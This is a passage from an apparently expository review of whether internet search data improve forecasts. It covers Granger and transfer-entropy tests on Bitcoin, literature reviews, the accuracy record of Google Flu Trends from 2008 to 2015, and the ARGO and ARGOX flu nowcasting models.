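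F = [(S₀ − S₁) ÷ k] ÷ [S₁ ÷ (n − m)]

Here n is the number of observations, m is the number of coefficients in the full equation, and k is the number of search terms. A large F means that searches improved the fit more than chance normally would. To test the opposite direction, the researcher swaps the two series and checks whether the target's past improves an equation for searches. Bordino and colleagues ran the test both ways and found that past searches helped predict trading more than past trading helped predict searches.

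The term "Granger causality" is misleading. If news of a takeover leads people to search today and trade tomorrow, searches will Granger-cause trading even if nobody traded because of a search. Such searches still help forecast trading because they are an early sign of the news, but a regulator could not calm trading by discouraging them.

### Bitcoin

Bitcoin has no earnings or dividends to value it by, so researchers expected public interest to strongly affect its price. Kristoufek (2013), in *BitCoin Meets Google Trends and Wikipedia*, compared the price with weekly Google searches and daily views of Bitcoin's Wikipedia page from May 2011 to June 2013, using models in which price and interest each depend on past values of both. He found that they influenced each other. More interest pushed the price higher when it was above its recent trend and lower when it was below.

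An ordinary Granger test gives searches one fixed coefficient. That coefficient would average these opposite effects and might be near zero even if searches mattered in both states. However, Kristoufek's Google series had only about 110 weekly values and covered two dramatic price spikes, so a few weeks could have determined the result.

Aslanidis and colleagues found influence in both directions in daily data from 2015 to 2021, which fits with Kristoufek's finding. They used transfer entropy instead of a Granger test, which normally assumes a linear relationship. Transfer entropy measures how much knowing past searches reduces uncertainty about the next return once past returns are known, whatever the shape of the relationship. To remove the part that arises by chance, they shuffled the order of the search data, recalculated the measure and subtracted the result.

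| From | To | Transfer entropy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Returns | 0.0058 |
| Returns | Searches | 0.0079 |
| Searches | Volatility | 0.0051 |
| Volatility | Searches | 0.0111 |

All four flows were statistically significant but small. For normally distributed variables, transfer entropy and Granger causality are equivalent, and a value of 0.0058 would mean that searches explain roughly 1% of the variance in returns that past returns leave unexplained. Bitcoin returns are far from normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide.

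The flows also changed over time. Aslanidis and colleagues divided the record into four periods of 575 days and found no significant flow in either direction in the first, from January 2015 to July 2016. They attribute the change to wider public interest in cryptocurrencies during the 2017 price rise. A forecaster who tested the idea in mid-2016 would have dropped it, while a test on the whole record would have hidden the early period without a significant flow.

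### Why passing the test need not improve forecasts

The Granger test checks only whether an effect exists, so with enough data a negligible effect will pass. For example, with 200 weeks of data and an equation containing a constant, two past values of the target and one past value of searches, a 2% cut in the sum of squared errors gives F = 4.0, just above the 3.9 needed for significance at the 5% level. The RMSE falls by only 1%. With 2,000 daily observations, a cut of about 0.2% in the sum of squared errors is enough for significance.

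As with share returns, error in estimating the coefficient can cancel a small gain. With 200 weeks of data, a true gain of 0.5% in squared error would vanish on new data, yet searches would still test as significant in about one sample in six. The measured gain in those samples would be at least 1.9%, nearly four times the true one, because a smaller gain would not be significant. Researchers who publish mainly significant results will therefore tend to report gains that shrink on new data.

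When many terms and lags are tested, some useless ones pass by chance. The 17 strong correlations among 46 terms in Liaoning are too many to be chance, but shared seasonality could explain them. A Granger test only partly controls for seasonality. If its baseline equation contains only the past two weeks of flu, those figures don't show whether it is October, when flu is about to rise, or May, when it is not. Searches for winter coats follow the seasons, so they may pass the test. Adding the month, or flu in the same week of earlier years, to the baseline would remove most of their apparent predictive value.

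Relations can also change after the researcher has fitted them, as Bitcoin's did. Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes (2018), in *Demand forecasting with user-generated online information*, cite a study in which the coefficients of some Google Trends indicators went from positive to negative over time. They could not tell whether the relationship had changed or had never been real. A Granger test on the whole record would hide the change in sign because it gives a single result for the entire period.

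### What reviews found about testing

In 2013, Kalampokis and colleagues reviewed studies that used social media data for prediction. According to Schaer and colleagues, more than a third of these studies claimed predictive power without properly testing it, either on data not used for fitting or with suitable measures of accuracy. The 2013 review did not cover search data.

Schaer and colleagues' review covered 61 forecasting studies, of which 87% used search data and the rest relied on sources such as social networks and product reviews.

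| Field | Studies | Tested on separate data | Adequate baselines | Reported gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic indicators | 14 | 93% | 21% | 86% |
| Financial markets | 7 | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Public health and environment | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Services, mainly tourism | 16 | 94% | 31% | 100% |
| Consumer goods | 14 | 93% | 21% | 93% |
| All | 61 | 93% | 18% | 95% |

The two reviews are not comparable, so the apparent large improvement in testing after 2013 may not be real. Schaer and colleagues included only studies that assessed forecasts, which excludes pure correlation studies like most of those above. The figure of 18% also needs care, because most of the 61 studies did compare their model with the same model without online data, which isolates what searches add. Many failed the review's standard because they left out simple established methods, such as the naive forecast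 or exponential smoothing, which predicts from a weighted average of past values with the most weight on recent ones. If one of those methods beats both versions of the model, a forecaster has no reason to use either version.

Even a separate test period leaves room for error. Some studies' test periods contained very few observations, and other studies did not make clear whether the model had received search data from future weeks. Only 34% of studies tested whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. In one study of exchange rates, no search model had a smaller squared error than the naive forecast, yet the statistical test favoured the search models and the author concluded that searches were useful. A Clark-West test can produce this disagreement.

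Schaer and colleagues then ran their own test on weekly sales of 78 video games, using Google searches for each title. The searches were highly correlated with sales. For forecasts six weeks ahead, fitted on 20 weeks of data, an AR model had a relative error of 1.34 against the naive forecast, and adding searches lowered it to 1.25. A study that compared only those two models could have reported a 6% improvement, even though both were far less accurate than the naive forecast. With 52 weeks of data, the AR model matched the naive forecast with a relative error of 1.00, and adding searches lowered it only to 0.99.

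## A system in public use: Google Flu Trends, 2008 to 2015

Google Flu Trends (GFT) moved the correlation method from journals into public use. From November 2008 to August 2015, Google published search-based estimates of current flu levels before the official figures came out, so researchers could later score the estimates as real nowcasts rather than reconstructions.

Google's *How we help track flu trends* (2008) presented Google Flu Trends as a way to use search data "for the public good". The service began in the United States and grew to cover 29 countries. According to *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google Flu Trends?* (Santillana, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), the head of the CDC's influenza surveillance team told *Nature* that she monitored it "all the time".

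### How Google built the model

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, a team from Google and the CDC, described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They aimed to estimate the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) in each of nine US regions. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (2011) that this percentage need not follow infections with the influenza virus.

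The team did not start from a list of flu words. It took the weekly search shares of the 50 million most common US queries and tested every query by itself with this regression:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε, where logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P is the share of doctor visits for ILI, Q is the query's share of searches, β₀ and β₁ are coefficients, and ε is the error. When both shares are small and β₁ is 1, P is nearly proportional to Q, so doubling the search share raises an estimate of 2.0% to about 3.9%.

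Each region had 128 weeks of data, from September 2003 to March 2007. The team fitted the equation on 96 weeks, measured the correlation between estimates and official figures in the other 32, and repeated this until every week had been used for testing. Four tests in each of nine regions gave 36 correlations per query, and the team ranked the queries by their average. A query therefore had to follow flu in all nine regions to score well, which made chance matches less likely.

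Next the team added up the shares of the best queries and found that using 45 of them worked best on the test weeks. All 45 concerned illness. Of the next 55 queries, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including some about high school basketball, which Americans play in the flu season. The fit dropped steeply when the team added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

The final model used the combined share of these 45 queries as its single Q. A query's influence therefore depended on how often people typed it, not on how well it tracked flu. The equation contained no past flu figures, so new official data had no effect on the estimates once Google had fitted the model.

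Ginsberg and colleagues tested the estimates on 42 weeks of data, from March 2007 to May 2008, that they had not used for fitting. The estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the official figures across nine regions, and the lowest regional correlation was 0.92. These results are strong, but they cover only one season, and the team did not compare the estimates with a baseline. They warned that panic among healthy people or the recall of a popular cold remedy could cause false alarms.

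### The 2009 pandemic

In the spring of 2009 a new influenza virus, A/H1N1 or "swine flu", spread across the United States, and GFT missed almost all of it. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten years of estimates with official surveillance and found that national GFT estimates stayed below the normal level from May to August 2009. GFT picked up about 3% of the spring wave, measured as illness above that level. In New York City, ILI reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the GFT estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

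Staff at Google and the CDC looked for the cause. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found that 48% of the searches in the model concerned complications of flu, such as pneumonia, or the symptoms of those complications. During the pandemic, people made far fewer of these searches than expected from the number of flu visits, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figures. The season also mattered, because Google had fitted the model only to the colder months. The CDC had reported no ILI data outside the flu season in the years used for fitting.

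On 24 September 2009 Google switched to a second model that used about 160 queries. Searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of the new model's query volume, up from 8% in the original. From March to December 2009 the new model had an RMSE of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the original. Much of that improvement is in-sample, because Google had fitted the new model on data up to 13 September.

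The two evaluations disagree about the original model's correlation in the first wave. Cook and colleagues reported 0.29, while Olson and colleagues reported an R² of 0.91, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. The periods differ by a few weeks, and Cook and colleagues left out two weeks around the start of May because of the intense media attention, although officials most needed an estimate then. A model that missed 97% of the excess illness could still have a correlation of 0.95 because correlation can be high even when the estimates are far too low. Cook and colleagues still concluded that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic.

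Google also replaced the old estimates on its website with the second model's retrospective estimates for the same years. The series available for download in 2010 therefore tracked the spring 2009 wave well at national level, but those estimates were calculated after the wave.

### Overestimates from 2011 to 2013

The second model did well nationally in the winter of 2010–11, with an R² of 0.95, but then began to overestimate flu. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that its estimates were above the official figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. In the first week of 2012, GFT's estimate was about 65% too high. Few people noticed, because flu was scarce that winter and the gap was only about 1.1 percentage points.

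The gap between Google's estimate and the CDC's figure was obvious the next winter. Winstein (2013), in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, charted a difference of 6.3 points for the week ending 19 January. Google's own review, *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues), later put it at 6.04, probably because the CDC had since revised its figure upwards. The review also shows what other models would have estimated in the worst weeks. Elastic Net, in the last column, is a regression that gives each query its own coefficient and shrinks the weak ones towards zero.

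| Week starting | Official ILI % | GFT as published | Same method, refitted on 2003–2012 | Elastic Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Dec 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | 6.17 | 5.26 |
| 30 Dec 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.38 | 5.15 |
| 6 Jan 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 7.62 | 6.20 |
| 13 Jan 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 8.21 | 5.82 |
| 20 Jan 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 7.44 | 5.39 |
| **MAE** | | 4.56 | 2.41 | 1.13 |

Copeland and colleagues wrote that they cared mainly about when a flu season started and peaked, and that the number of cases was generally a secondary concern. GFT also did badly on timing. Olson and colleagues found that it placed the start of the 2012–13 epidemic eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late, although the weekly R² was 0.90.

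Google's review understated the earlier errors, giving 1.13 points as the largest national error between the launch and the 2012–13 season. For the week of 20 September 2009, which began with the original model still in use, that model estimated 1.46% against an official 4.22%, an error of 2.76 points. The 1.13-point figure can only describe the second model's reconstructed estimates.

### Later versions and closure

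Google changed the US model again for the 2013–14 season. eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches* quoted a Google engineer, Christian Stefansen, as saying that the new version drew on the peak of the previous season. Copeland and colleagues described two changes, a correction for heavy news coverage and the move to Elastic Net. A year later, however, Stefansen wrote in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (2014) that the 2013–14 model was a retrained one "still using the original method". Outsiders could not tell which account was right. The model's estimates were lower than before but still exceeded the official figure in 23 of 31 weeks and overshot the peak by about 30%.

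For 2014–15 Google launched a US model that was the first version to take in official data as the season went on. It ran publicly for one season. In *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, a post of 20 August 2015, Google announced that it would stop running its own website and send the search signals to Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard, and the CDC. The post gave no accuracy figures for the last model.

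### Comparisons with official data alone

None of this settles whether GFT was less accurate than a forecast made without search data. Goel and colleagues had found in 2010 that it was not much more accurate than a simple projection from official data. Lazer's team later made the comparison twice. Its baseline predicted the current week's ILI from official figures two, three and four weeks old, with an adjustment for the week of the year. Its combined model added the current GFT estimate and GFT's recent errors. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) used the naive forecast as its baseline. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, with results from Lazer's team in the first two rows and from Katsikopoulos and colleagues in the last two.

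| Period | GFT | Official data only | Both combined | Relative error of GFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasons up to September 2013 | 0.486 | 0.311 | 0.232 | 1.56 |
| 30 weeks of 2013–14 | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.085 | 0.91 |
| March 2007 to August 2015, final official figures | 0.38 | 0.20 | – | 1.90 |
| Same period, first-published official figures | 0.42 | 0.27 | – | 1.56 |

Used alone, GFT was less accurate than the baseline in every comparison except the one covering the short period after the 2013 update, when its lead was too small to be statistically significant. Even official figures three weeks old were more accurate than GFT in the earlier seasons. The naive forecast was also more accurate than GFT in most weeks in all ten US surveillance regions. Excluding the period before the 2009 rebuild did not change GFT's average error, so the rebuild brought no visible improvement overall.

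The last two rows depend on timing and on which version of the CDC data is used. The CDC released each week's figure on the following Friday, and GFT's final estimate for the current week came a day later, on Saturday. A naive forecaster on a Friday therefore had a figure only one week old. Earlier in the week, GFT offered a provisional estimate while the latest official figure was two weeks old. The naive forecast in the third row also uses revised figures that were not available at the time. With first-published figures, the naive forecast's error rises from 0.20 to 0.27. GFT's error rises as well, although its estimates hardly used official data, so part of the change must come from how the test was scored. The CDC's first reports were missing for many summer weeks, when flu is low and errors are small.

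In some places GFT was no faster either. Olson and colleagues note that New York City's health department collects emergency department data daily, with a delay of about one day, the same as GFT's.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues drew the broad lesson that simple rules adapt to unstable situations better than complex models do, and the journal published commentaries disputing it. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argued that the naive forecast does well because it adapts, not because it is simple. If the average level of flu suddenly jumps, a model with a fixed average keeps making the same error every week until someone refits it, whereas the naive forecast is wrong once and then starts from the new level. A complex model could also adapt in this way. Castle added that the naive forecast fails when an epidemic is growing exponentially, because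 it is always a week behind.

In *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor objected that comparing one rule with one failed system on flu data cannot support a general conclusion. They also criticized the lack of any measure of uncertainty around the forecasts and recommended combining several models so that their errors partly cancel.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues answered the point about growth with new tests, in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022). They added a fraction a of the latest change to the naive forecast:

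ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁ + a(yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂)

For every value of a from 0 to 1, the mean absolute error was between 0.172 and 0.198, about half of GFT's, so the choice of simple rule hardly matters here. But the exchange doesn't show whether searches help a forecaster who already has the official figures, because it compares the simple rules with GFT alone. Only the combined model in the table shows whether searches add anything to those figures.

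### Why the estimates went wrong

Overfitting is a plausible cause of the system's errors. Google chose 45 queries from 50 million using data from only four winters, so a query could score well just by rising every winter. The results on new data are consistent with this. Olson and colleagues found that the original model's national R² fell from 0.91 in the fitting period to 0.64 afterwards, and the second model's fell from 0.94 to 0.73.

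Castle replied that forecasters can control overfitting by setting a strict threshold. With 10,000 useless candidates and a significance level of 0.0001, only one should get through on average. Katsikopoulos and colleagues answered that cutting 50 million queries to 45 had not saved GFT. With Google's 50 million queries, the same threshold would admit about 5,000 useless ones. No threshold removes seasonal queries such as basketball searches, because they do correlate with flu in the data. Reliance on winter patterns explains the 2009 miss well, but it is a poor explanation for 2013, when the second model overestimated an epidemic in the middle of winter.

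Google blamed the overestimate on heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 season, which, according to Copeland and colleagues, led worried people to search for flu. GFT had "spike detectors" to remove sudden bursts of searches, but Google had built them for bursts of three to seven days, and this one lasted the whole season. The effect would have to be large, because if β₁ was about 1, flu searches in mid-January must have been about 2.5 times as common as the official level of illness implied.

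Lazer and colleagues doubted this account. GFT was already running 65% too high a year earlier, before the surge in coverage. The bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic had also brought intense coverage, without similar overestimates from the 2009 model. And Google's chart of news coverage against GFT's errors, which is supposed to start in 2004, appears to contain no news data before 2010. The earlier scares are weaker evidence against Google's account than the early errors, because Google had fitted the 2009 model on data that included bird flu and the first months of swine flu, and so would have favoured queries that stayed steady in those episodes.

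Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search pages had contributed to GFT's errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, so someone who searched for flu might be prompted to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever. Searches for treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked GFT's errors. The timing also fits, since the long run of overestimates began in August 2011. But the evidence is circumstantial, because Google kept GFT's list of queries secret and outsiders had to guess at it with a public Google tool. Google explained the secrecy by saying that searches for one of the queries had jumped after the *New York Times* printed it in 2008.

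Whatever changed people's searches, Google could have reduced the errors by refitting the model. Its accounts of how often it did so conflict. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated the models every year, Copeland and colleagues wrote that it had not updated them because the 2009 model was performing well, and Stefansen wrote that it retrained the model once a year. The January 2013 figures above suggest that using data up to 2012 would have cut the average error from 4.56 points to 2.41, and that a better method would have cut it to 1.13. Google made that comparison after the season was over, and even 1.13 is poor. Over the last four of those weeks, repeating the previous week's official figure would have given an average error of 0.56, against 1.21 for Elastic Net.

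### A useful signal, badly combined

The combined model from Lazer's team is the best evidence that GFT's searches contained useful information. In the seasons up to 2013, GFT alone had an error 56% larger than that of the official-data baseline, but combining the two cut the baseline's error by 25%. In 2013–14 the cut was 64%. With only 30 weeks of data, the national result was not statistically significant (p < 0.20), but the improvement across regions was (p < 0.001).

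GFT's errors persisted from week to week, so even a badly wrong estimate could be corrected using earlier errors. For the week of 20 January 2013, GFT estimated 9.41%. Its estimate for two weeks earlier had been 5.78 points too high, which the CDC's report would have shown by then. Subtracting 5.78 gives 3.63%, against an official figure of 4.22%, so the error shrinks from 5.19 points to 0.59. The correction works less well while the error is still growing. For the week of 6 January, it reduces the error only from 5.78 points to 3.95. A regression can use the official figures themselves as well as this correction.

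Santillana and colleagues improved how the system weighted queries. They took the 100 queries that best matched flu up to March 2009 and refitted a model every week on the official data available by then, which lagged by two weeks. They used LASSO, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. The model usually gave no weight to "chaos tour", a query that had matched flu by coincidence. When it overshot the 2012–13 peak, it corrected the error two weeks later by giving less weight to "flu incubation" and more to "flu symptoms".

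In that season, the model by Santillana and colleagues had an RMSE of 0.9 points, against 2.2 for GFT, and was closer to the official figure every week. It estimated the peak at 7.7%, compared with 10.6% for GFT and an official figure of 6.1%. In the autumn wave of 2009, its RMSE was 0.6 points, against 2.3 for the original GFT model. Since both systems used the same kind of search data, most of GFT's error in those periods came from how Google combined the queries and then left them unchanged. But Santillana and colleagues compared their model only with GFT, not with a forecast from official data, and a model built on searches alone has no direct access to last week's flu level. The following year, *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, by Yang, Santillana and Kou, described ARGO, which includes this information by adding search data to an AR model.

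## Retrospective forecast tests: disease counts and economic figures

Researchers have run rolling forecast tests on past data for many models, including ARGO, with and without search data. They choose the search terms and the model after the outcomes are known, and usually work with revised official figures, so a good result may not carry over to live forecasting.

### Early tests on flu

In Goel's comparison from March 2009, the two latest flu reports predicted slightly better than searches, and a model that used both was only slightly more accurate than the flu reports alone. Goel thought searches might be more useful in countries where internet access has grown faster than the public health system.

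*Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data* (Doornik, 2010) used a stronger baseline. It predicted the percentage of doctor visits for ILI from its values one, two and six weeks earlier and from four calendar variables for winter, summer and holidays. The holidays matter because the percentage rises in the week of Thanksgiving and falls after school breaks. The baseline explained 97% of the variance in the level of ILI but only 58% of the variance in its weekly changes. A high correlation with the level is therefore easy to get, but search data could help predict the weekly changes.

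Doornik then gave the model 18 search terms. Nine were flu symptoms from a CDC list, such as *cough* and *high fever*, four were other flu terms, and five concerned holidays and children, such as *homework* and *Walt Disney*. A selection program kept the useful ones. Because the symptoms came from a public list rather than from a search for the best match with past flu, the test period had little influence on their choice.

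He also built a model from searches alone and subtracted its latest known error from each estimate, as in the January 2013 example. With official data two weeks old, this correction cut the RMSE of the original Google Flu Trends model from 0.58 points to 0.38 in 2007–08 and from 0.62 to 0.38 in 2008–09, close to the baseline's 0.36 and 0.41.

The table gives the RMSE of Doornik's own models in percentage points. The CDC's reports were two weeks behind at the time, so the two-week columns show how well each model estimated the current week.

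| Model | 2007–08, one week ahead | 2007–08, two weeks ahead | 2008–09, one week ahead | 2008–09, two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past flu and calendar | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Same model with search terms | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Searches alone, corrected | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Average of first and third rows | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Adding search terms to the baseline cut its two-week error by 31% in the first season but by only 7% in the second, when swine flu arrived in the final weeks. Averaging the baseline with the search model cut the error by 39% in the second season. Every gain was larger at two weeks than at one, as the reporting-delay argument implies. The size of the gains is uncertain because the two seasons had only 46 and 37 forecasts.

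Doornik also added the original Google Flu Trends estimate to the baseline as another predictor. Its coefficient was more than two standard errors from zero, but the forecasts got worse. Some of the selected searches did not come from sick people. *Tiredness* had a negative coefficient because searches for it peak in summer, and *child care* had a positive one. A model with only *cough*, *tiredness* and *child care* forecast about as well as the one with the full selection.

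### How ARGO works

ARGO, short for AutoRegression with GOogle search data, puts a full year of past flu and 100 separate search terms into one regression:

yₜ = μ + α₁yₜ₋₁ + … + α₅₂yₜ₋₅₂ + β₁x₁,ₜ + … + β₁₀₀x₁₀₀,ₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the logit of the ILI percentage in week t, xᵢ,ₜ is the logarithm of the search index for term i in the same week, μ is a constant, and eₜ is the error. The model uses recent weeks to estimate the current level and direction of flu, and weeks from six months to a year ago to locate the current week in the seasonal cycle.

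Yang and colleagues chose the terms with Google Correlate, a service, closed in 2019, that returned the queries whose search volumes had most closely followed a series the user uploaded. They uploaded CDC figures from January 2004 to 28 March 2009 and used the 100 terms it returned until May 2010. They then uploaded the figures up to 22 May 2010 and used the new list for the rest of the test, so neither list drew on data from the weeks it was used to estimate. The first list contained seasonal coincidences such as "march vacation" and "basketball standings". Most of them dropped out of the second, probably because the 2009 pandemic had brought flu in months when few people search for such things.

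The equation has 152 coefficients besides the constant, but Yang and colleagues fitted it on only 104 weeks, because they wanted it to follow changes in how people search. With more coefficients than observations, an ordinary regression has endless perfect solutions, most of them useless for forecasting. ARGO therefore minimises a sum with a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

sum of squared errors + λ × (|α₁| + … + |α₅₂| + |β₁| + … + |β₁₀₀|)

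The penalty drops weak terms. When the predictors are uncorrelated and on the same scale, it moves each ordinary estimate towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.10, a coefficient of 0.30 becomes 0.20 and a coefficient of 0.08 becomes zero. If several predictors carry similar information, the penalty tends to keep one or two and drop the others.

Yang and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, fitting on part of the 104 weeks and checking the errors on the rest. They wanted separate penalties for past flu and for searches, but 104 weeks were too few to choose both reliably, so they used one. Each week they moved the window forward one week and refitted all the coefficients.

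ARGO kept an average of 14 of the 100 search terms each week, while the earlier method by Santillana's team, which used no past flu figures, kept 38. Most flu searches therefore add little to last week's official figure, and a model without that figure has to reconstruct it from searches.

In the hidden Markov model behind ARGO, the best estimate with one search term is a weighted average of the forecast from past flu and the flu level that the searches imply, with weights inversely proportional to their error variances. If both are equally accurate, each gets half the weight and the RMSE falls by 29% compared with the forecast from past flu alone. If the typical search error is twice as large, the searches get a fifth of the weight and the RMSE falls by 11%. More terms help only if their errors differ. A news story about flu raises searches for many terms together, and averaging 100 of them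 does not remove that error.

### ARGO's results, 2009 to 2015

The test covered 29 March 2009 to 11 July 2015. For each week, every model had the CDC's figures up to the week before, and the search-based models also had the current week's search data. The table gives each model's RMSE relative to the naive forecast. AR(3) is an autoregressive model that uses the previous three weeks and is refitted on the same two-year window as ARGO.

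| Period | ARGO | AR(3) | GFT plus AR(3) | GFT | RMSE of naive forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 0.608 | 0.957 | 0.912 | 2.216 | 0.348 |
| 2009 pandemic | 0.640 | 0.813 | 0.580 | 0.773 | 0.600 |
| 2010–11 | 0.596 | 0.794 | 0.602 | 1.110 | 0.339 |
| 2011–12 | 0.807 | 1.051 | 1.382 | 3.023 | 0.163 |
| 2012–13 | 0.687 | 1.191 | 1.279 | 4.451 | 0.499 |
| 2013–14 | 0.306 | 0.969 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.350 |
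| 2014–15 | 0.438 | 0.928 | 0.906 | 0.700 | 0.465 |

Over the whole test, ARGO's root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 36% smaller than AR(3)'s. Yang and colleagues estimated that AR(3) had 2.4 times ARGO's squared error, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.56 to 3.69, which corresponds to an RMSE reduction of 20% to 48%. ARGO beat AR(3) in every season, by 21% in the pandemic and by 68% in 2013–14.

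Not all of this gain comes from searches, because ARGO also uses 52 past weeks of data, compared with three for AR(3), and applies the penalty. Yang and colleagues did not report results for ARGO without its search terms, which would have isolated the effect of searches. Still, their other results suggest that searches account for most of the gain. The search-only method from Santillana's team had a relative error of 0.915, about the same as AR(3). If the two models' errors were independent, their best weighted average would have a relative error of about 0.66. ARGO's 0.608 is a little better, perhaps because of its seasonal information.

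The week-to-week changes in flu point the same way. ARGO's changes had a correlation of 0.76 with the official ones, against 0.39 for AR(3).

Adding Google's published flu estimate to AR(3) cut the error by only 5% overall. The estimate helped a lot in the pandemic and the following season, although Google had built its second model partly on pandemic data, and it made the forecasts worse in 2011–12 and 2012–13. Lazer's team had cut its error by 25% using Google's estimates, partly because its baseline had only older official figures. AR(3) had last week's figure, so search data could add less. The table also includes a rare score for Google's last flu model, which ran in 2014–15 and had a smaller error than AR(3) but a larger one than ARGO.

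Weekly refitting shortened ARGO's errors but did not prevent them. In the week ending 2 May 2009, when swine flu was spreading, ARGO's estimate was too low because its past flu data suggested the usual spring decline. A week later, refitting had shifted weight from past flu data to searches. In the 2012–13 season, when a surge in searches caused errors in all the search-based models, ARGO's estimate of the peak was one week off, compared with two weeks for the Santillana team's method and about four for Google Flu Trends.

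The main test used the CDC's revised figures. Yang and colleagues repeated it with only the figures published at the time, and ARGO's accuracy hardly changed. They also ran ARGO on search data downloaded on 25 different days in April 2015. The estimates varied between downloads, but on average ARGO remained the most accurate method.

### Flu in individual states

Hospitals and health departments need local estimates, which are harder to make. The search index is noisier for a state than for the whole country because fewer people are searching, and the official state figures come from fewer clinics. Ning, Yang and Kou first extended ARGO to the CDC's regions. *Use Internet Search Data to Accurately Track State-Level Influenza Epidemics* (Yang, Ning and Kou, 2022) then extended the approach to states with a model called ARGOX.

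To estimate flu in California, for example, ARGOX first extracts flu signals from national, regional and Californian searches. It then combines them with recent flu figures from California, its region, the country and other states whose epidemics tend to move with California's. For a few states with weak links to the rest, it leaves out the other states' figures. Like ARGO, it refits on a two-year window.

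The test covered 49 states (all but Florida), Washington, DC and New York City from October 2014 to March 2020. ARGOX had an average squared error of 0.340, against 0.473 for the naive forecast, a reduction of 28%. Its RMSE was about 15% lower than the naive forecast's, whereas the national ARGO model reduced RMSE by 39% in its own test. ARGOX improved on the naive forecast in every season, most of all in the severe winter of 2017–18. It was the only method tested that beat the naive forecast in all 51 places. An earlier search-based model by Lu and colleagues, covering 37 states, had a squared error of 0.418 from 2014 to 2017, against 0.269 for ARGOX in the same states and years.

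The other baseline in this test, a vector autoregression, was even weaker than the naive forecast, with more than three times its squared error. It predicts each state's flu from last week's figures in every state, which takes about 50 coefficients per state. With only 104 weeks of data to estimate them, the model probably fitted noise. A separate autoregression for each state would have been a fairer test. The comparison included neither that nor a version of ARGOX without searches, so readers cannot tell how much of the 15% came from Google data and how much from neighbouring states.

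The CDC began to publish flu figures for some states in 2017 and for nearly all of them in late 2018. For the first three seasons, both ARGOX and the naive forecast therefore use state figures that the CDC had not yet released. Without those figures, a forecaster at the time might have gained more from searches than the test implies, but could not have fitted the model to state data.

### Cleaning the search data

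ARGO's search terms came mainly from Google Correlate, which no longer exists. Researchers now depend on Google Trends, where many flu terms have so few searches in a small state that the index is mostly zeros and noise. Djorno and colleagues asked whether cleaning these data would make them useful again. They started with 28,580 series, about 500 flu-related terms for each of 52 places (the country, the states and Washington, DC), and cleaned them in three stages.

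1. **Grouping.** They kept the 814 series with few zeros as they were and discarded those with almost nothing else. That left 8,841 patchy series, which a clustering program sorted into 341 groups with similar ups and downs. They then asked Google Trends for the combined searches of each group by joining the terms with a plus sign. This works better than adding up the separate downloads, because Google applies its privacy threshold to the total. In Tennessee, the terms "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were zero in 96%, 63% and 86% of weeks. Adding the three downloads left 60% zeros, but the combined request left only 40%.

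2. **Smoothing.** For each week, they fitted a smooth curve to a window of recent values and kept only its last point. The curve balances closeness to the data against bending. They smoothed 622 of the 1,155 remaining series and left the rest alone because their noise was low.

3. **Removing trends.** They tested each series for a long-term drift, which may reflect changes in vocabulary or in Google's methods and not in illness. Where they found one, they subtracted a fitted line or curve, or replaced the values with week-to-week changes. They estimated the trends on the data before the test period.

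Djorno and colleagues tested whether searches improve predictions of weekly US hospital admissions for flu. Their baseline was an ARIMA model, which predicts the change in admissions from the previous change and the previous forecast error. They refitted it on a moving window of 104 weeks, with and without searches. They call the results one-week-ahead forecasts, but their equation pairs admissions with searches from the same week, so in practice it produces nowcasts. The test covered 80 weeks over two flu seasons, from October 2022 to April 2024.

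| Search data in the model | National, squared error | National, RMSE | States, squared error | States, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ARIMA) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| Grouped | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
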